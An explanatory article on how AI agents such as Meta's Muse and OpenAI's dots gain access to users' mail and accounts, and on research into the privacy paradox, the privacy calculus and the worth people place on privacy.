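# Consent and data access for AI assistants when people act against their stated privacy preferences

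## How do AI assistants get into people's accounts, and what counts as consent?

An AI assistant, or AI agent, is a system built on a language model that takes actions for a user through connected accounts, apps or a browser. It can read the user's mail, fill in forms, move appointments and spend money, and the main safeguard is the user's permission. People often say they value their privacy but then give that permission broadly. Researchers debated this gap between what people say and what they do in web browsing and social media long before agents existed. With agents, a single permission can give access to more, and how much more depends on how the permission works.

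### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot answers text with text and holds little about a person beyond what they have typed. An agent combines the language model with other parts. *AI Agents and Memory*, a brief from the US think tank New America, lists an orchestrator that plans the task and picks the tools, connections to outside services such as calendars and mail, a memory that carries details from one session to the next, and credentials for logging in. In the brief's example of renewing a driving licence, a chatbot can explain the procedure, while an agent would file the application and book the test. To do that, the agent might need the person's calendar, medical records and bank statements.

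Several such products are on sale in late 2026. Meta launched Muse in September. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine (a separate computer simulated in software) in Meta's cloud, and Meta (2026) says it keeps working after the user closes the app. People have used it to cancel forgotten subscriptions and negotiate a lower internet bill, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). Three weeks later, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that also have their own cloud computers. A dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese text of OpenAI's launch announcement. On December 2, OpenAI opened dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. In one everyday use described in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and prepares a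 refund request. To notice this without being asked, the dot must already have access to the user's purchases.

Older chat products also become agents once a user connects an account. Claude can run code and use connectors, Anthropic's term for links to outside services. Since August, ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers have been able to set up tasks that start whenever a new Gmail message arrives (OpenAI, *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, 2026).

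Each of these connections depends on a grant, which is the user's act of giving an agent access to an account, a type of data or an action. The grant's scope is what it covers, such as reading mail but not sending it.

### Four routes into an account

**A sign-in screen that issues a token**

Apps that wanted data from another service once had to ask the user for the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the internet standard that replaced this practice, lists its problems. The app had to store the password and got far more access than it needed, with no time limit. The user could shut out one app only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. A break-in at any of the apps exposed the whole account. OAuth replaces the password with a token, a string of characters that stands for a particular scope and lifetime of access.

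1. The user chooses to connect Gmail. The assistant sends the user's browser to a Google page, together with the list of scopes it wants.
2. The user signs in to Google directly, so that the assistant never receives the password, and approves or declines the request.
3. Google sends the browser back with a code, which the assistant exchanges for an access token. Google can add a second credential, a refresh token.
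4. The assistant attaches the access token to each request for mail. Google's servers check the token and return the data if the scope covers the request.
5. When the access token expires, the assistant presents the refresh token and receives a new access token, with the same scope or a narrower one.

The fifth step happens without the user and turns one click into standing access that can last for months. The companies guard the tokens with some care. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), written for business customers, describes encrypted storage, access tokens that exist only for the length of a request, and a design that keeps all credentials out of the text the model processes. These measures protect against theft, but they don't prevent the scope from being wider than the task requires.

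**Operating-system permissions.** An assistant installed on a phone or computer can also get data from the device. Phone systems isolate apps from each other, and an app that wants the contacts, the microphone or the user's location must ask through a system dialog. The user can later change their answer in the settings. Desktop systems have broader permissions. A Mac user can let a program record the screen, and can also let it control other programs through features that Apple built for people with disabilities. An agent with both permissions can read and operate almost anything the user has open, including a mail program, even if the user never approved a mail scope. Such access also attracts attackers. Patrick Wardle, an Apple security specialist quoted by ABC News, advised people not to install Muse because malware on the same device could hijack the access Muse needs to function.

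**A logged-in browser.** Many websites offer no OAuth connection for agents. Since August, ChatGPT's cloud browser has been able to show the user a site's login screen. The user types the password, which OpenAI says the model never sees, and ChatGPT then works in the signed-in session, which may stay open for later tasks. Such a session normally has no list of scopes, so the agent can do whatever the account holder can do on the site unless the agent's maker sets tighter limits.

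With OAuth, the service that holds the data takes part in granting access and enforces its scope. When an agent uses a browser instead, the service has not agreed to the access and may object if it discovers the agent. ABC News reported that Amazon has blocked Muse and told its users that "unauthorized AI" breaks the site's conditions of use. The restaurant-booking service Resy has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

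**Stored passwords.** With the newest method, the assistant also handles the login. Dots can now sign in to websites with logins from ChatGPT's own password manager or from 1Password (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). The user approves the saved login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, according to Xcelcor's security guide, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). OpenAI says that 1Password logins stay hidden from the model, and Meta's credential store likewise lets Muse use a password without reading it. This addresses part of Hardt's complaint, because the model can't leak a password it has never had. But his complaint about breadth still applies, because an agent that logs in with a person's password gets access to the whole account, which OAuth was meant to prevent.

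### One grant to read an inbox

Suppose someone wants an assistant to find a flight confirmation and put the times in a calendar. The assistant asks for access to Gmail. Google publishes the scopes that an app may request and sorts them by how much they expose, with "restricted" as the strictest class. The main ones are these:

| Scope | What it allows | Google's class |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Viewing labels and headers, without the body of the message | Restricted |
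| Read only | Viewing messages and settings | Restricted |
| Send only | Sending mail on the user's behalf | Sensitive |
| Modify | Reading, composing and sending, without immediate permanent deletion | Restricted |
| Full access | All of the above, with immediate permanent deletion | Restricted |

Google puts reading mail in a stricter class than sending it, which may surprise people who worry mostly about what an agent will do in their name. For the flight confirmation the read-only scope is the natural choice. Nothing on the list limits reading by sender, date or subject. Some narrower scopes let an add-on view mail while the add-on is running, but these are of little use to an assistant that works in the background. The user who wanted help with one message has therefore exposed:

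- every message in the account, however old, with its attachments, and the sent mail as well as the received;
- the names of everyone the user writes to, and how often;
- receipts, bank notices, travel bookings and letters from clinics, from which a language model can work out a good deal about income, health and whereabouts;
- login codes and password-reset links from other services, so that access to the mail can become a way into other accounts;
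- mail settings, such as filters;
- whatever third parties have written, meaning people whose data the agent handles through someone else's account and whom nobody has asked.

Data can also spread beyond the app it came from. An agent may infer a health condition from one source and pass it to an unrelated tool during a task, a risk that New America calls cross-service leakage. *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, an analysis of an earlier ChatGPT agent by the campaign group Privacy International, found that details from connected apps could enter the account's memory when the user had memory switched on. The company that runs the agent's machine may have access too. Meta's policies forbid its staff to look inside a user's Muse machine, but one of its vice presidents acknowledged that the company technically could, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE.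 Meta has promised a version with encryption keys that only the user holds.

Narrower access is technically possible. OpenAI lets administrators of business accounts restrict a mail tool so that the model can search only messages from approved senders. A setting like that would be much closer to what the traveller in the example had in mind.

### Three acts that go by one name

When a company says that a user consented, it may mean any of three things.

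Users accept the terms of service once, at sign-up, and those terms govern what the company itself may do with their data. Much of this takes effect through default settings, which apply if the user does nothing, so a person can use a product for a year without learning that they had a choice. Axios reports that Meta may use what people ask its models unless they switch this off. Privacy International found that the earlier ChatGPT agent also had training on consumers' data turned on by default, and argued that it should have been off until the user chose it.

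In other cases, the user has connected an account to the assistant. This choice is more visible, and some products now offer finer control over it. When OpenAI's first consumer agent was new, New America complained that people could only grant sweeping authority or none. That is no longer true of Muse, whose users can let it read their mail without letting it send any, and can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. The complaint still fairly describes the access a website gives a signed-in browser.

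Consent can also mean approving a single action. Muse has a second program, the Sentinel, which checks each proposed action and either allows it, blocks it or asks the user to approve it. Emails and purchases need the user's approval, while lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised go ahead, partly because Meta's executives feared that people who got too many requests would approve them without thinking. OpenAI requires confirmation before an app changes anything in an outside system, and business administrators can also require it before an app reads data.

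Approvals of this last kind mostly cover what an agent does, but privacy depends heavily on what it reads. By the time a person is asked to approve a reply, the agent has usually read the correspondence behind it, using a connection the person approved weeks earlier. The privacy of an inbox therefore depends almost entirely on the second act, approving the connection. The third, approving individual actions, is much better at preventing unwanted emails or purchases than at protecting privacy.

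### When consent is valid

On the usual view, agreement counts as consent only under certain conditions. The person must be *informed*, meaning they understand what will happen to the data. The consent must be *specific* to a stated use and *freely given*, so that refusal is a real option. It must also be *revocable*, so that the person can withdraw it later. Much of this thinking comes from medical ethics, and privacy law has its own versions of the conditions.

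Agents do best on the last of these. A user can disconnect a service at any time, but this stops future reading and may not erase what the agent has already learned. Muse has a separate "forget" instruction for that. Whether consent is freely given depends on the setting. Nobody has to install Muse, but an employee whose firm uses ChatGPT Enterprise will find dots switched on by default and may feel less able to object. Specific consent is harder to obtain, since much of an agent's appeal is that users do not have to list its tasks beforehand. A single request can set off actions across dozens of services, and New America says the user neither authorises nor sees these actions. Users also cannot easily give informed consent to uses that no one has yet thought of.

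These conditions matter because so much of privacy protection rests on notice and consent, the model in which a firm discloses its practices and the user agrees or declines. The model has its roots in a code of fair information practices that an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare proposed in 1973. Under the code, organisations could not keep secret files on people, or use their data for a new purpose without their consent. It also included duties unrelated to consent, such as keeping records accurate. When commerce moved onto the web in the 1990s, the United States had no general privacy law, and its regulators urged websites to post privacy policies and pursued firms that broke them. This was easy for regulators, who had only to compare a firm's conduct with its own notice, and for firms, which could write the notice as they liked. The model also had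 a principled justification, since people differ in what they want to keep private and it leaves the decision to them.

That principle holds only if people's choices reflect what they want. The privacy paradox is the reported gap between the privacy people say they want and what they do. One explanation, the privacy calculus, is that people share data when they expect the benefits to exceed the risks. Another, resignation, is that people would prefer control but believe companies will take their data regardless.

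## Do people really act against their stated privacy preferences?

Both explanations assume that there is a gap to explain, and researchers have used "privacy paradox" to describe two different gaps. Some mean that people who worry about privacy share as much as people who don't. Others mean that people share more than they themselves want to. Evidence against one claim does not necessarily refute the other, and much of the dispute comes from treating them as the same claim.

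### Where the term comes from

In 2001 Barry Brown of Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories noticed "something of a 'privacy paradox'" among internet users, who said they worried about privacy but gave it up for rewards as small as supermarket loyalty points. *Getting the Privacy Calculus Right* (Kezer, Dienlin and Baruh, 2022) traces the term to Brown's report. The term became common after 2007, when Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne used it in the title of an article on disclosure. The review *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* (Kokolakis, 2015) credits both. *I wonder how, I wonder why* (Gerber, 2020) groups the theoretical explanations proposed since then under eight headings, one of which is that the paradox is an artefact of how researchers measured it.

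The term "privacy paradox" matters outside universities because people draw political conclusions from it. According to *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021), some commentators argue that behaviour reveals how much people value privacy, and that lawmakers should therefore regulate less. Their opponents reply that biases, manipulation and inconvenience distort behaviour. A company could make the first argument about users who connect their inboxes to an agent, since they were all free to decline.

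### What people did in the experiments

Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt (2001), in *E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce*, compared what shoppers said about privacy with what they told a talkative sales program. In December 2000, 206 volunteers, nearly all students, came to a laboratory at Humboldt University in Berlin to shop online for a camera or a winter jacket. They would spend their own money, with a chance of a 60% discount. Before shopping, they filled in a questionnaire about what kinds of information they would reveal online and signed a privacy statement. One version of the statement cited their rights under EU law and described the recipient of the data as a reputable European company. A harsher version said the data would go to an anonymous entity for unknown uses.

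An animated assistant called Luci then offered to ask up to 56 multiple-choice questions. Some helped with the purchase, such as how strong a zoom the shopper wanted, but others had little to do with it, such as how photogenic or conceited shoppers thought they were. Every question had a "no answer" button, but the 171 people in the final analysis answered 85.8% of the questions on average. The most worried group, whom the researchers called "privacy fundamentalists", answered 86%, only about ten percentage points fewer than the "marginally concerned". The wording of the privacy statement had no significant effect on how much people told Luci.

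That result made the experiment famous, but the experiment also produced a rather different one. Before the questions began, Luci's page had a field for a home address, with no reason given and a button to skip it. Of the 42 marginally concerned shoppers, 27 entered their address, compared with 13 of the 50 fundamentalists. Shoppers who stated more concern were therefore much less likely to disclose their address, a difference that later accounts tend to omit. For example, *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) cites the experiment for the claim that more and less concerned shoppers disclosed the same amount. The 13 fundamentalists are still hard to explain for anyone who denies the paradox altogether, because they gave their address in return for nothing, and six of them had signed the harsher statement.

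The Berlin shoppers had expressed worry about privacy but had not promised to withhold anything, so they did not clearly break their word. Norberg, Horne and Horne ran a more direct test. They asked students whether they would disclose particular pieces of personal information, and some weeks later a market researcher asked the same students for that information. The students disclosed more than they had said they would. Because the study compared each person's forecast with their own behaviour, it bears on whether people go further than they intend. However, an actual request puts some pressure on a person that a hypothetical one does not. The students may have misjudged how they would respond to that pressure, and we cannot tell from the experiment which of their two answers they would have stood by later.

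The pizza experiment is the best known of the three. In autumn 2014, a student club at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) offered every undergraduate $100 in Bitcoin, and 3,108 signed up. Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, used the sign-up process to study privacy. They asked students to list five friends whose Bitcoin addresses they would like to know. They also asked a randomly chosen half to list three friends they would like to share a free pizza with. Among the 1,543 students who saw both requests, 5% gave only invalid email addresses without the pizza offer, and 2.5% did so with it.

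Entrepreneur's *98 Percent of College Students Gave Up Their Best Friend's Email* presented the MIT pizza experiment as a story about greed, although the article adds that 94% of students gave addresses without any pizza. The pizza halved the number of students who refused, but few refused even without it. The email addresses were also easy to find, since anyone could look them up in the university's online directory, which the researchers used to check the answers. However, the students also revealed who their friends were, which the directory does not show, and nobody had asked those friends for permission. In that respect, the experiment resembles connecting an inbox to an agent, which can also reveal information about people who haven't consented.

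Athey and colleagues had asked the students how important it was that their peers, the wallet provider or the government could not trace their Bitcoin transactions. Students who cared a great deal gave up their friends' addresses about as readily as the rest. This is not very surprising, since a student can object to the government tracking their payments without minding that a Bitcoin club knows who their friends are.

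Another part of the experiment gets much less attention but is harder to dismiss. Each student chose one of four digital wallets, shown in random order, which differed in who could follow the student's transactions. When a wallet that worked like a bank account came first, 78% of students picked it, against 65% when it came later. About 29% chose one of the wallets that best hid transactions from a commercial provider when such a wallet came first, and the share fell by 13 percentage points when none did. Athey and colleagues found that the order swayed students who had called this kind of privacy important just as much as the others. Giving students a comparison of the wallets' privacy features made only a small difference.

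The wallets also differed in convenience, and a student can think privacy important and still care more about a good mobile app. But the wallets' order on the page changed neither their privacy nor their apps, so if it changed which wallet students chose, at least some students were not choosing according to a settled preference. One weakness in the measure of preference is that the researchers counted students who skipped a privacy question as caring a lot about privacy, though the results held when they counted these students the other way or left them out.

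### How much a small correlation can tell us

Experiments like these measure behavior at one moment. Surveys cover the concerns and habits of many more people, and mostly show that the two are related. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Baruh and colleagues pooled the results of earlier studies. Across 37 studies, as Kezer and colleagues report, people who were more concerned about privacy tended to share less information online (a correlation of −0.13).

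A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two measures have no linear relationship. Squaring it gives the proportion of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, which here is less than 2%. If concern and sharing both follow the usual bell curve, a correlation of −0.13 means that about 54% of the more concerned half of the population would share less than the median person, compared with 46% of the less concerned half. Concern makes a difference, but it would be a poor predictor of what any particular person does.

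The figure could be low even if no one acts against their wishes. Survey questions measure concern imprecisely, which pulls correlations towards zero. When nearly everyone shares something, as with Luci's questions, there is little variation to predict. Worried people may also post as much as others but restrict who can see it.

A correlation between privacy concern and sharing across different people may also have another cause, such as age. Dienlin, Masur and Trepte reduced this problem by surveying the same people three times. *Disentangling the Paradox of the Privacy Paradox on Social Media* (Wang, Dienlin and Metzger, 2026) reports that people in that study who were more concerned than others shared less, and that people who became more concerned also shared less than before. The second result is more persuasive because stable traits such as upbringing cannot explain a change within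 one person. It still does not prove that concern reduced sharing, since a news story or a bad experience could affect both.

Wang and colleagues' own survey covered 1,398 adult social media users in the United States. They asked separately about privacy from other users and privacy from institutions such as companies and governments, and compared each kind of concern with the steps people take against that kind of intrusion. A one standard deviation increase in concern was associated with an increase in protective behaviour of 0.22 standard deviations for other users and 0.24 for institutions. These relationships are stronger than the one in the meta-analysis, but the survey measured protective steps, while the meta-analytic figure is for sharing. The survey also relied on people's reports of their own behaviour, whereas the Berlin researchers had a log of every click. People who have just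 said they are very concerned may be inclined to remember being careful.

Together, the surveys are good evidence against the claim that concern makes no difference. Dienlin and Trepte called the paradox "a relic of the past" in 2015, and they were probably right about that version of it. The surveys are much weaker evidence on whether people share more than they want to. If everyone shared ten more facts about themselves than they wanted to, they would all be acting against their own preferences. Worried people would still share less than unworried people, and the correlation between concern and sharing could be very strong. Conversely, if the people who worry most also have the most to gain from sharing, the correlation might be zero even though everyone shares exactly as much as they want.

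To find out whether people overshare, researchers have to compare how much each person says they want to share in a given situation with how much they then share. Norberg and her colleagues came close to doing this, but a meta-analysis of correlations cannot, however many studies it includes.

### Solove's objection

Solove thinks it is a mistake to look for an explanation, because people's behavior doesn't contradict what they say. In surveys, people state how much they value privacy in general, whereas in experiments they decide whether to give a particular piece of information to a particular recipient, based on the risk. Someone can value privacy highly and still think a particular disclosure is harmless. Solove's example is a shopper who gives a retailer their address for a dollar, expecting some catalogues in the post. The same shopper would behave very differently if a stalker asked.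 The sale therefore shows only that the shopper valued the risk from this retailer at less than a dollar, not how much they value privacy or even their address.

Solove supports this with a study of students' social media profiles by Zeynep Tufekci. Many of the students displayed their religion, politics and sexual orientation, but the odds that a man would list his phone number were three times those for a woman. He suggests that women could easily imagine unwanted calls, while few students saw much danger in people knowing their favourite films or even their romantic status. On this view, students who seemed careless were paying attention to risk, but they disagreed with the researchers about which information was sensitive.

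Solove also distinguishes privacy from secrecy. People who disclose information give up only part of their privacy. Someone who gives information to a shop, for example, may still expect the shop not to sell it, and may have legal rights if it does. People can also value the right to choose whether to disclose, for themselves and for others, even when they do disclose.

These points are a good answer to the claim that people who hand over data do not care about privacy. They explain the sharing of friends' email addresses, where the risk was slight, better than the answers to Luci's questions about cameras. Solove suggests that the Berlin shoppers expected no harmful use of their answers, but more than half of the original volunteers had signed a statement that nobody could tell them how their answers would be used. They may have trusted the university anyway. The researchers tried to prevent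 this by keeping their distance from the participants, but it is hard to know how well that worked.

The wallet choices are harder to reconcile with Solove's argument, because moving a wallet up the page does not change its risks. Solove accepts that people make snap judgements and that small changes in a situation can affect them. This supports his main point, that it is unsafe to infer someone's values from one choice. But it also means that people can choose badly by their own standards, which still needs explaining. The theory would be too accommodating if it counted whatever a person does as their assessment of risk at that moment, because no behaviour could then conflict with a preference.

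Cofone also denies that there is a paradox, but attributes the behaviour to uncertainty about what will happen to the data. In his online experiment, 357 people were offered a larger coffee voucher if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink, or a smaller one if they did not. They could decide immediately or wait a week for details of the website. When waiting cost nothing, 22% waited. This fell to 14% when waiting cost a dollar, and rose to 61% when deciding immediately cost a dollar. Cofone concludes that people want to keep their options open until they know more. That may be so, but waiting also saved the 61% a dollar, so the jump is weaker evidence than it looks. The experiment also did not compare people's choices with their stated concern, so it does not show how often people act against what they say they want.

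### Comparing like with like

The principle of compatibility, from the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen, is a more general version of Solove's complaint. It holds that an attitude will predict behaviour well only if both concern the same action, target, context and time. A question such as "How concerned are you about your online privacy?" should therefore be a poor guide to whether someone uses their real name on one website. Similarly, a researcher who wanted to predict whether people eat biscuits would do better to ask about biscuits than about how much they care about their health.

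The principle predicts that the more closely the question matches the act, the stronger the relationship between them should be. Solove's argument alone makes no such testable prediction. Wang and colleagues describe two earlier results that agree with this prediction. Baruh and colleagues found that concern was unrelated to whether people used social media, but was related to what they shared and how they protected themselves. In a later analysis by Masur, concern about companies personalising content predicted information sharing better than general concern about being recorded online.

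The three experiments vary a good deal in how well their questions match the behaviour:

| Experiment | What people stated | What they did | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiekermann and colleagues, questions | Willingness to reveal personal details online | Answered a shopping assistant | Partial |
| Spiekermann and colleagues, address | Willingness to reveal their identity online | Gave or withheld a home address | Close |
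| Norberg, Horne and Horne | Willingness to disclose particular items | Disclosed the same items later | Close |
| Athey and colleagues, friends | Wish to keep Bitcoin payments private | Gave friends' email addresses | Poor |
| Athey and colleagues, wallets | Wish to keep Bitcoin payments private | Chose a Bitcoin wallet | Close |

The Berlin data provide a check on this principle. Besides the fundamentalists and the marginally concerned, the researchers had identified one group that mainly disliked revealing its identity and another that mainly disliked being profiled. Among the identity-concerned, 8 of 34 gave their address, but 33 of 34 were in the highest of three bands for how much they told Luci. Among the profiling-averse, 16 of 45 gave their address and 35 of 45 were in the highest band. Each group was more careful than the other about its main concern, as the principle predicts.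 The numbers are small, though, and the identity-concerned were, oddly, more willing to give their address under the harsher privacy statement.

Poor matching therefore explains part of the paradox, and perhaps most of what the pizza story seems to show. But a gap remains in two of the three cases where the match is close. The students in Norberg's study disclosed more than they had predicted, and MIT students who preferred private payments were still influenced by the order of a list. The gap in these cases is between what people want or intend and what they do when someone asks or when one option is slightly easier. That is a narrower and more believable claim than that people do not mean what they say about privacy.

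### What the numbers on agents can show

People have long tried to demonstrate the privacy paradox by comparing a poll with a sales figure. In a column for the Austrian newspaper Der Standard, Spiekermann noted that 88% of people said they worried about who had access to their data, while 845 million people were active on Facebook, and called this a discrepancy. People could easily make the same comparison for AI agents. Meta opened Muse first to iPhone and Android users in the United States (Schenck, 2026, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*). *Meta's Muse Draws Privacy Criticism After 900,000 Downloads in 1 Week* (Zetik, 2026), which summarizes WIRED's reporting, gives the app's first-week downloads as 900,000. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey cited by Cofone, 81% of respondents thought the risks of data collection outweighed the benefits.

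The survey is seven years older than Muse and had no questions about agents, so it is only a proxy for the worry people might express today. Even a new poll with the same result would not show that people act against their stated preferences. If 81% of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States are worried, about 50 million are not, and all 900,000 downloads could have come from them. The concern about Muse that ABC News reported came from experts, who may not use it themselves. Unless the same people both adopt a product and worry about it, this is ordinary disagreement between different people.

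Some people surely do act against their stated privacy preferences, but the two figures don't show how many. A download is a weak sign of what someone has agreed to, because a person can install Muse and never connect an account. According to Zetik, testers found that Muse repeatedly pressed users to connect their email, bank accounts and documents, so the decisions that matter for privacy come after the download. Counting how many users connected an inbox, and how much access they granted, would show more about their behaviour than counting downloads.

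The closest studies that measured concern and behaviour in the same people are about voice assistants, and Wang and colleagues summarise three of them. In one, people who were more concerned did not tell the assistant less. In another, concern was not significantly related to whether people intended to adopt one. But in a study of smart speakers, Lutz and Newlands found that more concerned people were more likely to turn the speaker off during private conversations and to delete its recordings. Concern may therefore influence how people use such a device more than whether they get one.

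If agents are similar, one would expect worried users to install them about as often as others do, but to grant narrower access. A fair test would ask people, before they connect an account, what they want the agent to read, then compare each answer with the access that person grants. Even then, the available permissions could distort the results. If someone wants an agent to see only an airline's messages, but the sign-in screen offers the whole inbox or nothing, the data will show that person either sharing far more than they wanted or refusing access.

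## Do people share because they judge the trade worthwhile?

If the privacy calculus theory is right, someone who says they value privacy but connects their inbox to an assistant has decided that the help is worth the risk, and the broad access they grant fairly reflects what they want.

### From a theory of behaviour to a rule

In 1977, Robert Laufer and Maxine Wolfe described a "calculus of behavior" in which people weigh the possible consequences of revealing something about themselves. Peng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 later studies of the theory in *Rethinking the Trade-Off* and note how much uncertainty the original version contained. Laufer and Wolfe thought that people could not be sure whether they would still control the information in future, or how society and technology would change.

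*Information Privacy Concerns, Procedural Fairness, and Impersonal Trust* (1999) then applied the theory to commerce. Because customers who give a company their data depend on strangers, Culnan and Armstrong proposed that fair procedures could take the place of personal trust. They found that when customers were told explicitly that a company followed fair information practices, those willing to let it profile them were no less concerned about privacy than those who were unwilling. In the terms of the calculus, the promise had lowered the harm that worried customers expected, which a promise can do whether or not the company keeps it. The content of the promise doesn't always matter either, since the Berlin shoppers told Luci about as much under the harsh privacy statement as under the reassuring one.

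Most researchers now use the version of the privacy calculus in *An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for E-Commerce Transactions* (Dinev and Hart, 2006). The paper used data from 369 respondents to model people's intention to provide the information needed to buy things online. Privacy concerns made people less willing to provide it, but trust in the internet and personal interest in what it offered could together outweigh the risks they perceived. The model treats respondents' own beliefs and worries as the drawbacks of sharing, and mostly leaves out the uncertain future that troubled Laufer and Wolfe.

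Applied to an assistant, the theory comes down to a rule:

**Grant access if B > (p₁ × C₁) + (p₂ × C₂) + …**

B is the benefit of the grant. Each C is the severity of one possible harm, and each p is its probability. Survey researchers rarely ask for these quantities. They usually ask people to rate statements about risk and usefulness, then check which ratings go with willingness to share. Beke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Consumers' Privacy Calculus* that common measures such as privacy concern largely omit the benefits and generally omit how likely people think each consequence is. The rule is therefore stricter than most of the research behind it, but it makes clear what a user would need to know to judge the trade.

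### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a user is deciding whether to give an assistant access to their email for a year. They expect it to save them 27 hours, which they value at $20 an hour, so B is $540. They can think of two things that might go wrong:

| Possible harm | Probability | Cost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses the connection to get into other accounts | 2% | $5,000 | $100 |
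| The assistant sends a confidential document to the wrong client | 10% | $1,000 | $100 |
| Total | | | $200 |

The $540 benefit exceeds the $200 expected cost, so the user should connect the account. The same user could truthfully tell a pollster that they worry about AI and privacy, because a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 is worth worrying about.

This calculation depends on probabilities that the user has guessed. If the real chance of theft were 10%, the expected cost would be $600 and granting access would be a mistake. The break-even point is just under 9%, and a sign-in screen gives the user no way to tell whether the chance is 2% or 9%. The calculation also leaves out harm to the people who wrote the emails, unless the user cares about it.

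The rule is also limited because it only compares a grant with a refusal. If a connection limited to travel and appointments would save $450 of time at an expected cost of $50, its net value would be $400, against $340 for the whole inbox. The broad grant would still pass the test, even though it is the worse choice.

### When the benefit comes first

In the example, a dollar lost next year counts as much as a dollar gained today. Many people don't weigh the two equally. Economists call it present bias when people give extra weight to the present over all later times. Alessandro Acquisti of Carnegie Mellon University applied the idea to privacy in 2004.

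In another invented case, an assistant offers to look through a user's bank account for forgotten subscriptions. The user expects to gain $60 immediately and to lose $100 on average later, through fraud or misuse of the records. Under the rule, they should refuse. But if they count later losses at half their value, they weigh the $60 gain against a $50 loss and grant access.

Unlike ordinary impatience, present bias can make people reverse their own decisions. Suppose someone asks the user today whether they would connect the bank account next month. Both the gain and the loss lie in the future, so the user halves both, compares a $30 gain with a $50 loss, and says no. When next month comes, the $60 gain is immediate but the loss still counts as $50, so the user says yes. Both answers are sincere, and the user has learned nothing new in between.

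Present bias could explain why the students in Norberg's experiment disclosed more than they had forecast, though the pressure of a real request could also explain it. Present bias also encourages people to leave old connections in place, since checking them takes ten minutes today and the protection comes later. But it can also discourage sharing, because an assistant that takes an evening to set up and saves time only afterwards will put off the same impatient people.

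A defender of the privacy calculus can accept all of this and still say that users weigh benefits against costs. But their answer depends on when they are asked, and it isn't obvious that the one they give at the sign-in screen should count for more than the one they gave a month before.

### Two prices for the same privacy

If people weigh privacy against other things, it should be possible to estimate what it is worth to them. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, tried this with real money. Over three weekend days, research assistants approached women entering two clothing shops in a mall near Pittsburgh and offered each a gift card for filling in a short survey. The survey was a decoy, and the researchers wanted to see which of two cards each shopper took. Her purchases would not be linked to her name with the $10 card but would be with the $12 card, so choosing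 anonymity cost her $2.

The assistants handed some shoppers one card and then offered to exchange it for the other, with both bins of cards within arm's reach. Other shoppers started with neither card and chose one.

| How the shopper met the choice | Chose the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Already held the anonymous card | 52.1% |
| Free choice, anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Free choice, identified card described first | 26.7% |
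| Already held the identified card | 9.7% |

A shopper who values anonymity at more than $2 should leave with the $10 card in any of these situations, and one who values it at less should leave with the $12 card. The researchers assigned the 349 women to groups at random, so the four percentages should have been about the same, but shoppers were five times as likely to choose anonymity when they already had it. The order in which the cards were described in the free choice also seemed to matter, though that difference was only marginally significant. Confusion is an unlikely explanation, because in a fifth group, where the anonymous card was also the more valuable one, 95.7% took it.

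These figures also give a rough estimate of how many shoppers had a settled preference. Assuming nobody prefers whichever card they don't hold, about 10% would have chosen anonymity from either starting point and about 48% would have chosen the extra money. The choice of the other 42% depended on which card they started with. So the calculus may describe a majority of these shoppers well enough, at least at a price of $2, while failing for a large minority.

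Economists distinguish *willingness to accept*, the least money a person would take to give something up, from *willingness to pay*, the most they would spend to get it. Willingness to accept is usually higher, probably because people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Acquisti and colleagues calculated a ratio of about 5.5 between the two for their shoppers, compared with an average of 2.9 for ordinary private goods. The 5.5 is approximate because it rests on the assumption that every shopper valued anonymity at either nothing or exactly $2.

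In *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, Winegar and Sunstein (2019) found an even wider gap in a survey of 2,416 Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but would want $80 a month, 16 times as much, to allow access to it.

The theory has trouble with a person who puts two different prices on privacy, because its rule uses only one. Suppose the user with the email assistant, who was $340 better off after allowing for theft and mistakes, also values privacy for its own sake. At $5 a month, losing it costs them $60 a year and they should connect the account, but at $80 a month it costs $960 and they should refuse. Which figure they use may depend on how the product presents the choice. A request to connect an inbox asks them to give up privacy they have, while a setting that lets the company train on their data unless they object requires effort to get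 privacy back. The same person might refuse the request and leave the setting alone, even if the benefit and risk were the same.

The survey figures need some caution because nobody had to pay or give up anything. Shane Frederick, a marketing professor at Yale, suggested another reading to Acquisti and colleagues. People who name a very high selling price may mean that their dignity is not for sale, and people who offer very little may object to having to buy privacy at all. Both prices would then reflect the same opinion about who is entitled to the data. This seems plausible for a survey but less convincing for shoppers with real gift cards at stake.

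People's privacy preferences can be orderly even when the prices they put on their data are unstable. Winegar and Sunstein's respondents demanded significantly more for data described as including health information than for data described as including demographic details, as one would expect if they were thinking about consequences. *Revealed Privacy Preferences* (Lee and Weber, 2025) found that many people choose quite consistently when money isn't involved. Participants made a series of trade-offs between sharing two kinds of personal information. For 63 percent, all the choices could have come from a single ranking, meaning that they never picked one option over another and later revealed the opposite preference. That is about as many as in experiments on other kinds of choice. But when participants also had to put prices on sharing their information, only a third were consistent across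 both tasks.

This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from putting a dollar value on privacy. Agents seldom ask their users to do that, so the price experiments may exaggerate how confused people are when they grant access. But users still have to compare an hour saved with a stranger reading their letters, and those have no common unit either.

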